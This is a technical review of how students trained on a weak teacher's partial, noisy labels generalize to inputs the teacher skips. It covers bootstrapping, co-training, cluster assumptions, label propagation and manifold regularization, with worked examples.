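# How correct behavior spreads to inputs a weak supervisor cannot label

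## A teacher that labels only some of the inputs

Weak supervision is a way of training a machine-learning model on labels that are cheap to produce but usually incomplete and sometimes wrong. An engineer writes a few rough rules, or prompts a language model, to label examples instead of paying people to label thousands by hand, then trains a second model on the resulting labels. The second model is often more accurate than the source of its labels. More surprisingly, it often does well on inputs that the source did not label, even when those inputs were left out of training. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) names this second effect *coverage expansion*.

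The running example is a rule for sorting film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise it gives no label. The rule is the *teacher*, which can be any rule, model or person that labels some inputs, perhaps wrongly, and *abstains* on the rest. A doctor who marks some scans "healthy" or "ill" and leaves the unclear ones blank is a teacher, and so is a language model whose low-confidence answers an engineer throws away. Each label from the teacher is called a *pseudolabel* because it may be false. For example, a review that calls watching the film an incredible burden gets a positive label. The *student* is the model that trains on the pseudolabels. It usually has a richer representation of the inputs than the teacher does. For instance, a neural network pretrained on a large body of text already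 places "dreadful" near "horrible", while the rule has no entry for "dreadful".

The teacher gives pseudolabels to the inputs in the *covered set*, S, and abstains on those in the *uncovered set*, T. The two-word rule covers 6% of the film reviews in the IMDb collection and leaves the other 94% in T.

Teachers in practical use tend to have more rules. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) collects 22 datasets and the rules people had written for them. For example, it has ten rules for spotting spam on YouTube, nine for sorting news articles by topic, and 73 for spotting spam text messages. Each rule votes for a label or abstains, and a majority vote or a statistical model merges the votes into one pseudolabel per input. If every rule abstains on an input, it gets no pseudolabel. According to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022), students usually train only on inputs that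 at least one rule labels.

With language models, the teacher is often a smaller model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reviews a procedure that goes back to Burns and colleagues (2023). Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, have it produce labels of its own, and fine-tune a large model on those. If the large model then outperforms its teacher, the result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*. This kind of teacher labels every input, so T is empty unless someone discards some of its labels.

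### Splitting the error

A student can improve on its teacher in two places, and a single accuracy figure mixes them. Write P(S) and P(T) for the shares of all inputs that fall in each set. Then

total error = P(S) × error on S + P(T) × error on T.

Suppose a teacher labels 40% of the inputs (S) and leaves the rest (T) unlabeled. It mislabels 10% of S, and its student errs on 6% of S and 15% of T. The student's total error is 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 11.4%. The natural baseline uses the teacher's labels on S and a coin flip between two possible labels on T, for an error of 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.50, or 34%. The student improves on this by 22.6 percentage points. Of these, 1.6 points (0.4 × 0.04) come from *pseudolabel correction*, which means that the student makes fewer errors on S than the pseudolabels it trained on. The other 21 points (0.6 × 0.35), or 93% of the gain, come from *coverage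 expansion*, which means that the student does better than guessing on T although it trained on no labels from T.

The proportion of the gain that comes from correction depends heavily on coverage. If the teacher covers 95% of the inputs at the same error rates, the gain shrinks to 5.55 points, 3.8 of which come from correction.

Lang and colleagues trained two students on the same pseudolabels from the two-word rule, and they report accuracy separately for S and T and for negative and positive reviews. One student is a bag-of-words classifier, whose only input is the review's word counts. The other is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors.

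| Accuracy (%) | Negative, in S | Positive, in S | Negative, in T | Positive, in T | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (two-word rule) | 89.5 | 67.1 | abstains | abstains | n/a |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5 | 67.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 50.1 |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5 | 69.1 | 85.8 | 74.9 | 81.8 |

The bag-of-words student has the same accuracy as the teacher on S and calls every review in T negative. Word counts contain enough information to do better, since the same kind of classifier reaches 84.9% when trained on true labels. But the student can fit the pseudolabels perfectly by putting a large weight on each of the rule's two words and none on any other, and the training objective doesn't reward using any other words. The SentenceBERT student gets most of T right, and its overall accuracy is 81.8%, compared with 89.4% for the same classifier trained on true labels. On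 S, it clearly corrects the teacher on negative reviews, but its two-point improvement on positive ones is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (4.6 points).

### Wrong labels and missing labels

Both effects make a student look better than its training labels, but only one involves correcting wrong labels. In the earlier example, the teacher labels a review positive when it calls the film an incredible burden. Suppose that nine other reviews mean nearly the same thing but say "horrible" instead of "incredible", and the teacher correctly labels them negative. A student that treats all ten alike has to give them one label. By choosing negative, it matches nine of the ten pseudolabels and corrects the wrong one. A review that just calls the film a burden, with no adjective, belongs to T, where there are no pseudolabels to correct. The student's answer then depends entirely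 on what it treats as similar to that review.

A student can be wrong on S only where it disagrees with the teacher or where the teacher is wrong, so its error rate on S is at most its rate of disagreement with the teacher plus the teacher's own error rate. For example, a student that copies a teacher with 10% error on S also has 10% error there. No such bound holds on T, where a student can be wrong on every input even if it matches every pseudolabel in S, because the labels on S place no logical constraint on the labels outside it.

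Correction is not guaranteed either. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study teachers that label every input and students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels. They construct two worlds in which the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's squared error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The results differ because the student reproduces the part of the teacher's errors that it can represent and filters out the rest. In another example, two worlds have identical unlabeled data, and a student of the same teacher beats that teacher by 3 in one world and falls short of it by 1 in the other. Some true labels would show which world is the actual one. A person can often supply them on S by checking a sample of the teacher's work, but this may be harder on T, particularly if the teacher abstained because the inputs were difficult.

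### Why two standard tools do not apply

In one of the simplest models from the long-standing theory of learning from noisy labels, each true label has a fixed chance of flipping before it reaches the student, and that chance depends only on the class. More data then helps, because the correct labels around any given input come to outnumber the flipped ones. A rule, however, labels "the incredible burden" positive every time, so more such reviews only repeat the mistake. Lang and colleagues formalize this by treating the pseudolabel and the true label as deterministic functions of the input, with no random process between them. Noise models also describe only errors in labels, so they don't cover the inputs in T, which have no labels.

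Guarantees from the literature on combining rules don't account for either effect. Lang and colleagues show that when two classes are equally common and the teacher has the same error rate α and the same coverage in each, a bound published by Fu and colleagues in 2020 reduces to P(S) × 4α(1 − α) + P(T). With the earlier figures of 40% coverage and α = 10%, this guarantees only that the student's error is at most 74.4%, more than double the 34% error of the teacher with a coin flip on T. The bound counts every input in T as a mistake, and even on S it allows the student 36% error, where the teacher has 10%.

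Importance weighting looks more promising because it is meant to adapt a model from one population of inputs to another. It applies under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) defines the method as reweighting each training example by a density ratio, which is the input's probability in the target population divided by its probability in the source population. If night-time photographs make up 10% of the training set and 50% of later use, each one counts five times, and each daytime photograph counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times.

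This weighting fails when the teacher abstains. No input in S occurs in T, so every labeled example gets weight zero. The inputs in T have probability zero in the training data, so for them the ratio divides by zero. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, call the requirement overlap, meaning that the source must give every target input at least some minimum probability. Without overlap, the method can't be applied unless it is modified. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) finds that a variety of other methods have much the same requirement. More labels from S do not remove it. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a theorem about a family of covariate-shift problems in which no learner that ignores the unlabeled target inputs reaches zero error, however many labeled source examples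 it has.

### Color or shape

Looking at the unlabeled inputs in T is not enough, as a toy case shows. Every covered input is either a red square, with label 1, or a blue circle, with label 0. The uncovered inputs are red circles and blue squares. One student groups inputs by color and another by shape.

| Input | Pseudolabel | Student that groups by color | Student that groups by shape |
|---|---|---|---|
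| Red square (S) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red circle (T) | none | 1 | 0 |
| Blue square (T) | none | 0 | 1 |

Even if every pseudolabel is correct and the supply of examples is unlimited, both students fit S perfectly and disagree on every point of T. If the label stands for color, the first student has 0% error on T and the second has 100%. If it stands for shape, the errors are reversed. Cross-validation, which tests each student on a held-out part of the training data, gives both a perfect score. Two other meanings of the label fit S equally well: label 1 might mean that an object is both red and square, or that it is at least one of the two. Averaged over all four possible meanings, each student has 50% error on T, the same as random guessing.

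This average is a small instance of a general result. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, judged learning algorithms only by their error outside the training set. Loosely speaking, he proved that for any two algorithms, as many possible truths favor one as the other. People often object that later inputs normally resemble the training inputs, so error strictly outside the training set is an odd thing to care about. They also object that the possible truths are not all equally likely. The first objection does not apply when the teacher abstains, because T lies outside the training set by definition. Coverage expansion depends on the second objection, which still holds.

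Johansson and colleagues give the same construction with two numerical coordinates in place of color and shape. A threshold on either coordinate fits the source without error, but on the target one threshold is always right and the other is always wrong. They conclude more generally that if two hypotheses fit all the observed data and satisfy every assumption, but differ on the target, the target labels are not identifiable. This holds for any learning method.

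So the tie-breaker has to come from outside S. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses unlabeled target inputs and a few target labels to select among the possible meanings of the training labels. In the toy example, one labeled red circle decides between the two students. With more cues, one label may not be enough. In an example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), color, shape and size all fit the training set, and learning that color is not the task leaves shape and size still tied. Target labels of this kind are unavailable for tasks that no one can check, which makes it hard to know whether to trust the student's answers on them.

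Without such labels, a trained network still breaks the tie. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on data in which two features predicted the label equally well. The networks came to represent color more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture. Color was also the easiest of the three for a simple classifier to decode from the untrained networks, and texture the hardest. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered each a red line and a yellow gem. Most went to the gem, apparently choosing color over shape. But when a green line replaced the red one, many went to the line. The likely explanation is that the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in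 both the red and green channels, and different agents had learned to rely on different channels, even though only the random seed varied between their training runs. A follow-up test supported this explanation, though less firmly than Ramanauskas and Şimşek had expected, and some agents fitted neither pattern.

These are small networks on artificial tasks, but they show that a student may group inputs differently from how a person would. A student's *similarity structure* is the set of inputs it treats alike, as determined by its representation, architecture and training. Any account of coverage expansion needs an assumption that links this structure to the true labels. Roughly, inputs that the student treats alike should mostly share a true label, and most of T should have such neighbors in S. The 2024 theorems derive error bounds from these two conditions. In the toy example, the student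 that groups by color meets both conditions if the label stands for color. If the label stands for shape, the student fails the first condition on every point of T, and we cannot tell which case holds from any measurement on S.

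## Bootstrapping and co-training, 1995 to 2004

### From two seed words to a whole corpus

The word "plant" can mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, wrote a program that learns to tell the two apart starting from a couple of seed words. The program uses two regularities of language to determine which uses of a word are similar. A given word near "plant" usually indicates the same sense wherever it occurs, so "plant life" is nearly always about living things. A writer who uses "plant" several times in one document also tends to mean the same thing each time. Yarowsky checked the second regularity on 37,232 hand-labeled examples of ambiguous words. When a word occurred more than once in a document, it had the document's majority sense 99.8% of the time, but only about half of the examples came from such documents.

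For "plant", the procedure goes as follows:

1. Collect all 7,538 occurrences of the word, each with its surrounding text and no label.
2. Label the occurrences that come with "life" as living things and those that come with "manufacturing" as factories. This gives 82 and 106 pseudolabels and leaves 7,350 occurrences, or 98%, unlabeled.
3. Train a classifier on the pseudolabels. Yarowsky used a ranked list of clues, such as "animal" a few words away (living) or "equipment" a few words away (factory). The strongest clue present decides each case alone.
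4. Apply the classifier to every occurrence. Wherever the probability of a sense exceeds a threshold, that sense becomes the pseudolabel.
5. Optionally, extend the dominant sense in a document to its other occurrences of "plant".
6. Repeat from step 3 until the set of unlabeled occurrences stops changing.

The seed words are a teacher that covers only 2.5% of the inputs. After the first round, the student's own confident predictions serve as pseudolabels, so S grows and T shrinks. The two regularities reinforce each other. One document in the corpus mentions "plant and animal life" and later "bacterial and plant cells". The first phrase contains a seed word, step 5 carries its label to the second, and "cells" can then become a clue in other documents. By the last round, the strongest clue is "plant growth", ahead of both seed words.

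The threshold in step 4 is essential because a program that accepted all of its own predictions at once would just reproduce the classifier it started with (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Training*).

Across twelve ambiguous words, Yarowsky's best version averaged 96.5% accuracy, compared with 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand labels and 63.9% for always choosing the more common sense. The comparison slightly favors the bootstrapped version, because the hand-trained classifier didn't use the document regularity. Without that regularity, bootstrapping reached 95.5%.

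The choice of seeds also matters. Two seed words per target word gave an average accuracy of 90.6%, and words taken from dictionary definitions gave 94.8%. For "sake" (benefit or Japanese drink), two seed words gave only 59.6%, well below the 82.8% from always guessing the more common sense, while dictionary seeds gave 95.8%. Yarowsky's general explanation is that a single word can't represent a sense with many different uses.

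Wrong labels can spread in the same way as correct ones. Yarowsky's program removes a label from an occurrence if its probability falls below the threshold, and he reports that most early mistakes correct themselves. But a strong misleading clue can persist. To counter this, he periodically widened the window of surrounding words and randomly varied the threshold.

### Two views of a web page

*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) turned this kind of procedure into a general method. It assumes that each input has two parts, or *views*, and that either view is enough to determine the label. For a web page, one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of the links that point to it. *Co-training* fits one classifier to each view and uses each one to label examples for the other. If a link's text is "my advisor", for example, the page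 behind it probably belongs to a faculty member, so the link classifier can label that page. The page classifier may then learn that "research interests" also indicates a faculty page. Yarowsky's program fits the same scheme, with the identity of the document as one view and the words around "plant" as the other.

Blum and Mitchell tested the method on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities. The task was to recognize course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. They set aside 263 pages for testing and used labels for 12 of the rest, three course pages and nine others, leaving 776 unlabeled. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier picked the one page it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated most likely not to be. These pages joined the shared training set with their new labels. The error rates below are averages over five random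 splits of the data.

| Test error (%) | Page text | Link text | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the 12 labeled pages only | 12.9 | 12.4 | 11.1 |
| After co-training | 6.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |

Labeling every page "not a course page" gives 22% error. Co-training more than halved the error of the page classifier and of the combined one, but it barely helped the link classifier, perhaps because links contain few words. The experiment covered one task on one small collection, and Blum and Mitchell said further experiments were needed to explain the pattern.

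### Why independence spreads labels

Labels may not spread even when both views are sufficient. If the links to a page merely repeated its text, neither classifier could add anything to the other. Blum and Mitchell's main theorem therefore assumes that the views are independent given the true label, which means that the link text carries no information about the page text among course pages, or among other pages.

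Take a teacher that reads only links and a student that reads only page text, and consider the pages of one class, say course pages. The teacher mislabels a share α of the course pages that it covers. The student gets an unknown share e of course pages wrong. Whether the teacher is right, is wrong or abstains depends only on the link text, and within the class this has no connection with the page text. So the student's error rate is e in all three cases. With two possible labels, the student disagrees with the teacher exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. The rate of disagreement on covered course pages is therefore

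d = (1 − α)e + α(1 − e) = α + (1 − 2α)e,

and if α is below one half,

e = (d − α)/(1 − 2α).

Suppose α = 0.2 and d = 0.26. Then e = 0.06/0.6 = 0.1. To check this, take 1,000 covered course pages. The teacher labels 800 correctly, and the student gets 80 of these wrong. The teacher mislabels the other 200, and the student gets 180 of these right. That makes 260 disagreements, or 26%.

The student's error is also 10% on the course pages that the teacher skips. In this simplest form of coverage expansion, fitting the pseudolabels on S lowers the error on T by the same amount as on S. Lang and colleagues restate Blum and Mitchell's result in this form and show that it is a special case of their own 2024 bound. With more than two classes, the student and the teacher can both be wrong and still disagree, so the formula gives only an upper bound on the error.

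Under independence, d cannot fall below α. Even a perfect student disagrees with 20% of the pseudolabels in the example, and no student can copy the teacher's mistakes, because their locations cannot be predicted from the page text. Independence also answers the objection that a rule's mistakes are not random noise. A rule based on link text mislabels the same text every time, but the pages behind that text are a random sample of their class, so to the student the mistakes look like random flips, which more data can average out.

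As a result, the first rule can be very poor. Suppose "handouts" appears on 30% of course pages and 10% of other pages, and a rule labels only the pages containing the word as course pages. The rule is wrong on 70% of course pages and 10% of the others. Blum and Mitchell's theorem requires only that these two error rates total less than 100%. Given enough unlabeled pages, any method that can learn the task despite random label noise can then use this rule's labels to train an accurate link classifier.

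Blum and Mitchell first call this assumption somewhat plausible for web pages, because different people write a page and the links to it, but then point out that their own theorem gives reason to doubt it. If the two views are independent within each class and every combination within a class can occur, only four ways of labeling the inputs keep the views in agreement: the true labeling, its exact reverse, and the two that put everything in one class. The unlabeled data would then nearly determine the answer, and a slight hint would be enough to pick out the true labeling.

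The formula also shows that independence fails in the film-review example. The two-word rule mislabels 33% of the positive reviews that it covers, but Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student disagreed with the rule on at most 29% of those reviews in each of five training runs. The formula would give this student a negative error rate, which is impossible. The failure is unsurprising because the student and the rule take the same words as input.

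Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (2001), brought the theory closer to practice with an error bound justifying rules that abstain on some inputs, but they still assumed independence.

### Expansion on a two-sided graph

Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), replaced independence with a much weaker condition. They consider only the positive class, such as course pages, and assume that each classifier is either confident that an input is positive or has no opinion. For any set of page texts and any set of link texts on which the classifiers might be confident, the positive inputs fall into three groups: those with two confident views, one or none. The distribution is *ε-expanding* if, for every such pair of sets,

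P(exactly one view confident) ≥ ε × min[P(both confident), P(neither confident)].

The expansion condition can be pictured as a graph. Each page text is a dot on the left, each link text is a dot on the right, and each web page is a line joining its text to the text of its links. A dot is colored if a classifier is confident about it. A line with only one colored end is a page that one classifier can label for the other. If no such line exists, the colored dots are disconnected from the rest, and neither classifier can label a new page for the other. Expansion rules out such disconnected groups, as well as groups that only a few lines connect to the rest.

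In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, page texts and link texts both fall into equally common clusters, and the student always gives a whole cluster the same label. Independence would require every positive page-text cluster to be connected to every positive link-text cluster. Expansion can hold when each is connected to only three, provided the overall pattern is well connected, as a random pattern of this kind usually is. The student's similarity structure reduces the number of connections needed, because only sets made of whole clusters have to expand. A student that treated each page separately would need many more connections.

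Suppose ε = 0.5 and at least one view is initially confident on 4% of the positive inputs. Both classifiers train on this 4% as positive examples. If they learn perfectly, both views become confident on all of it. By the expansion condition, at least another 2% of the positive inputs then have exactly one confident view, which brings the confident set to 6%. The next rounds bring it to at least 9%, 13.5%, 20%, 30% and 46%. From then on, the inputs still missing from the confident set are the smaller group in the condition, and each round adds at least a third of them to the set. After twelve rounds, it contains more than 95% of the positive inputs. Under independence, a single round would have reached nearly all the positive inputs.

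Real classifiers do not learn perfectly, and the theorem allows for some inputs that they miss. If ρ is the share of positive inputs in the confident set at the start, the number of rounds needed to reach a given final error is at most a constant times

(1/ε) × log(1/final error) + 1/(ε × ρ).

Halving ε doubles this number. The second term is larger than necessary, since the rounds needed by a set that grows by a fixed factor each round depend only on the logarithm of 1/ρ. The requirement on the classifiers is stricter, because in every round each can miss at most ε × (final error)/8 of the inputs it trains on, which is about 0.3% for ε = 0.5 and a final error of 5%.

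Expansion is sufficient for co-training to succeed. It is also nearly necessary, because co-training stalls whenever the confident set cannot grow. The condition is stricter than necessary, though, because it requires every possible pair of sets to expand, including pairs that co-training would never produce.

### When a confident label is wrong

The theorem also assumes that a classifier is never confident and wrong. Some simple learners satisfy this. For example, if the positive inputs fill a rectangle, the smallest rectangle around the known positive examples never extends beyond the true one. Neural networks are not guaranteed to satisfy the assumption. The theorem does not cover seed words that mislead the student, which can occur in Yarowsky's program.

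Balcan and colleagues examined wrong labels only with a rough calculation and a simulation. They built graphs with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clusters on each side and linked each cluster on the left to three on the right. Each link had a small probability (10%, 1% or 0.1%) of leading to a cluster of the opposite class. Starting from a few positive clusters, confidence spread quickly through the positive class and, after some delay, through the negative class too. At all three error rates, overall accuracy rose at first and later fell.

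Their calculation predicts when accuracy stops rising and starts to fall. Let *cov* be the share of positive inputs in the confident set and *opp* the share of negative inputs wrongly in it. The growth rate of *cov* is roughly proportional to cov × (1 − cov), and that of *opp* to opp × (1 − opp). If the two classes are equally common, accuracy peaks when these rates are equal, at cov + opp = 1. The confident set then contains half of all inputs, which matches the true share of positives. Someone who knew that share could in principle stop there, but without a stopping rule, the calculation ends with every input labeled positive and accuracy at 50%.

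This calculation assumes that both classes expand evenly and at the same rate, so it can't bound a particular student's error on T. Such a bound requires a theory that tracks faulty pseudolabels as they spread.

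## Clusters, density gaps and manifolds, 1999 to 2009

Co-training needs inputs with two parts, each sufficient for the label. A photograph has no obvious second part, so many researchers treated each input as a whole and used a measure of distance between inputs. They worked in *semi-supervised learning*, where a student is trained on a few labeled inputs and many unlabeled ones. The labels are normally correct, and the labeled inputs are normally a random sample of all inputs. An abstaining teacher, by contrast, may give wrong labels and may skip every input of some type.

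Unlabeled inputs show only which inputs are common and which are rare. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien, 2006) describes three assumptions that connect this information to the labels.

### Three related assumptions

The *cluster assumption* is that inputs in the same cluster usually share a label. A cluster is a set of inputs that can be connected by short paths that stay in regions where inputs are common. A class may have several clusters. For example, positive reviews could form two clusters, one of reviews that praise the acting and one of reviews that praise the plot.

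*Low-density separation* is the assumption that the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few inputs. Chapelle and colleagues give the example of handwritten zeros and ones. A digit exactly on the boundary would probably look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. Low-density separation is equivalent to the cluster assumption, because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster into two classes. But the two versions suggest different algorithms. A student can find the clusters and then label them, or it can push its boundary away from the unlabeled inputs without finding any clusters.

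The *manifold assumption* is that inputs with many coordinates lie close to a surface of much lower dimension, called a manifold. An image of a printed digit may have hundreds of pixels, but if such images differ mainly in position, tilt and thickness, they lie near a surface with about three dimensions. The assumption covers only the inputs, so methods based on it also assume that labels vary slowly along the surface, and they measure distance along the surface. Two points on neighboring turns of a spiral, for example, are close in a straight line but far apart along the spiral.

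Chapelle and colleagues derive all three assumptions from the principle that inputs close together in a dense region should have labels that are close too. Applying this principle repeatedly along a path gives the cluster assumption, and applying it on a surface gives the assumption that labels vary slowly along a manifold. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) instead treats the manifold assumption as the special case in which the clusters are low-dimensional surfaces.

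In either arrangement, these assumptions imply that inputs the student treats alike mostly share a true label, provided that the student's similarity structure matches the clusters or the surface. Coverage expansion also needs each cluster in T to connect to something in S, which the assumptions do not guarantee.

### Moving the boundary into a gap

A support vector machine separates two classes with the widest possible empty margin on either side of its boundary. The *transductive* support vector machine also keeps unlabeled inputs out of the margin. It searches for the labeling of those inputs that allows the widest margin, which favors boundaries that run between clusters.

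In Joachims's chapter of the 2006 book, the task is to classify six short documents. The first is labeled A and contains words about nuclear physics, and the last is labeled B and contains words about cooking. A straight boundary can produce any of the 16 labelings of the four documents in between. The boundary with the widest margin puts the second and third documents in class A and the fourth and fifth in class B, as a person would. The third document shares no informative word with the first, but the pattern of words that occur together places both in the same cluster.

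With 100 unlabeled inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible labelings, so practical algorithms approximate the search. One trains an ordinary support vector machine on the labeled inputs, uses it to label the rest, and retrains repeatedly while slowly raising the weight of the unlabeled inputs. This is a form of self-training, like Yarowsky's program. Retraining on its own predictions can help the student because it maximizes a margin, which moves its boundary away from the unlabeled inputs. It would not help a student that only minimized its number of mistakes.

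Joachims tested the method in 1999 on Reuters news articles. It improved most on an ordinary support vector machine when there were few labels. With 17 labeled articles, the improvement grew as the number of unlabeled articles rose from 206 to 3,299. Other researchers nearly halved the error on news articles with 16 labeled examples. But results were mixed on a collection of standard non-text problems, and in a study of protein function the transductive version did significantly worse than the ordinary one. Joachims suggests that preferring wide margins may be wrong for some tasks, and that the approximate search may sometimes miss the best labeling.

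*Entropy minimization*, which Grandvalet and Bengio present in the same book, penalizes uncertain predictions on unlabeled inputs. If the student gives an input probability p of being positive, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of a two-class prediction is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at 0.9 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. Probabilities near a decision boundary are close to 0.5, so a boundary through a dense region leaves many inputs with high entropy, and moving it into a gap lowers the total. But the entropy penalty is low for any confident prediction, right or wrong. A student that confidently classifies every unlabeled review as negative also has almost no entropy, and only the labeled inputs and the limits on what the student can represent prevent this solution.

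### Passing labels along a graph

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, represent the inputs as points in a graph. A link between points i and j has a weight Wᵢⱼ, which is larger for more similar inputs. Their method, a form of *label propagation*, keeps the labeled points at 1 or 0 and chooses values f for the others that minimize

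the sum over all links of Wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

At the minimum, each unlabeled point's value is the weighted average of its neighbors' values. An algorithm can find these values by repeatedly replacing each unlabeled value with that average until the values stop changing. Points with values above 0.5 then get label 1.

Take five points in a row, with the first labeled 1 and the last labeled 0.

| Weights of the four links | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
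|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0 |

With equal links, the value falls by the same amount at each step, and the middle point is a tie. Weakening the third link amounts to opening a gap between points 3 and 4, so points 2 and 3 now clearly belong with point 1, and point 4 with point 5. The label stops spreading at the gap because a large difference across a weak link adds little to the penalty. In the second graph, the evenly spaced values from the first row would give a total penalty of 0.19, while putting most of the drop on the weak link reduces it to 0.08.

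The same numbers come from an electric circuit. In their chapter of the 2006 book, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux describe each link as a resistor whose resistance is one divided by its weight, with the labeled points held at fixed voltages. The resistances in the second row are 1, 1, 10 and 1, which total 13, so 10/13 of the voltage drop is across the third link and 1/13 is across each of the others. The numbers also come from a random walk that starts at an unlabeled point and repeatedly moves to a neighbor, choosing each one with a probability proportional to its link's weight. The starting point's value is the probability that the walk reaches a point labeled 1 before a point labeled 0.

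In label propagation, the graph is the similarity structure, and it is set without using the labels. In the earlier example of red squares and blue circles, suppose objects of the same color have a link of weight 3 and objects of the same shape have a link of weight 1. The unlabeled red circle is then linked to the red square (labeled 1) with weight 3 and to the blue circle (labeled 0) with weight 1, so its value is 0.75 and it gets label 1. Swapping the two weights changes its value to 0.25 and its label to 0. Someone has to choose the weights, and correct labels on S are not enough to check that choice.

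The basic method keeps every given label fixed, including the teacher's mistakes. Later versions allow the labels to change, with a penalty equal to the squared change. Suppose three covered inputs are all linked with weight 1, and the teacher labels them 1, 1 and 0. If squared differences between neighbors are penalized twice as heavily as squared changes to labels, the best values are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.57. All three are above 0.5, so the student changes the third pseudolabel from 0 to 1. This is pseudolabel correction if the teacher was wrong about that input, but it introduces an error if the input was a true exception.

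### Manifold regularization

Label propagation gives values only to the points in the graph. A student that should also classify new inputs has to learn a function. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, add the graph penalty to the objective of an ordinary learning method. The student chooses the function f that minimizes

(average loss on the labeled inputs) + γ_A ‖f‖² + γ_I × (average of Wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))² over all pairs of inputs).

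The first term rewards fitting the labels. ‖f‖² measures the complexity of f over the whole input space, and γ_A sets how strongly the method penalizes it. The last term includes the unlabeled inputs and penalizes functions that change quickly between similar inputs. γ_I sets the strength of this penalty. If γ_I is zero, the method reduces to a support vector machine or to regularized least squares, depending on the loss.

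Suppose the data form two interlocking crescents, each with one labeled point. An ordinary support vector machine places its boundary halfway between the two labeled points, where it may cut through both crescents. The graph links each point to its close neighbors, so a function with a small third term stays nearly constant along each crescent and changes in the space between them. Because f is defined for every possible input, it can be applied to new inputs without building a new graph.

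### When unlabeled inputs provably help

Several theorems from 2007 and 2008 concern how many labels a student can save. *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) defines clusters as the connected regions where the density of inputs is at least some chosen level. It assumes that the same label is more likely at every point in a cluster. The student finds the clusters and gives each one the majority label among its labeled inputs.

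For cluster j, let δⱼ be its share of all inputs multiplied by the average lead of the more likely label over the other one. If the student knows the clusters and has n labeled inputs, its expected error inside them exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most

2 × the sum over clusters of δⱼ exp(−n δⱼ²/2).

Suppose two clusters each contain half of the inputs, and 90% of the inputs in each cluster share a label. The lead is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so δⱼ = 0.4. The bound is 2.9 percentage points with 50 labels and 0.05 points with 100. Without the cluster assumption, typical bounds shrink at a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, so doubling the number of labels at best halves them.

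A student usually has to find the clusters from m unlabeled inputs. This adds a term to the error bound that shrinks like a power of 1/m if the clusters have clear gaps between them and no arbitrarily thin parts. If unlabeled inputs are plentiful, the error still falls almost exponentially with the number of labels.

The guarantee covers only the clusters. Rigollet shows that unlabeled inputs do not improve the rate in the sparse regions between them, so they cannot improve the rate for the total error unless almost no inputs lie there. The exponential rate also depends heavily on δⱼ. If only 51% of the inputs in each of the two clusters share a label, δⱼ falls to 0.01, and it takes 80,000 labels to reach the same exponent as 50 labels did in the earlier example. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) notes that the result therefore does not hold uniformly over all distributions,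 as such bounds usually should.

Rigollet's labeled inputs are a random sample, so every large cluster soon contains some. An abstaining teacher, however, may skip a whole cluster. The majority vote then has no labels to count there, and more labels elsewhere do not help. If the teacher labels part of a cluster and most of those labels match the cluster's more likely label, the majority vote extends that label to the rest of the cluster. That would be coverage expansion, with the unlabeled inputs determining how far each label should spread.

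*Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2008) examines why unlabeled inputs help in some problems and not in others. In its model, inputs come from a mixture of components, and the quantity to be predicted varies smoothly within each. The components may overlap or have a gap between them. Whether unlabeled inputs help depends on the width of that gap compared with the spacing of the data.

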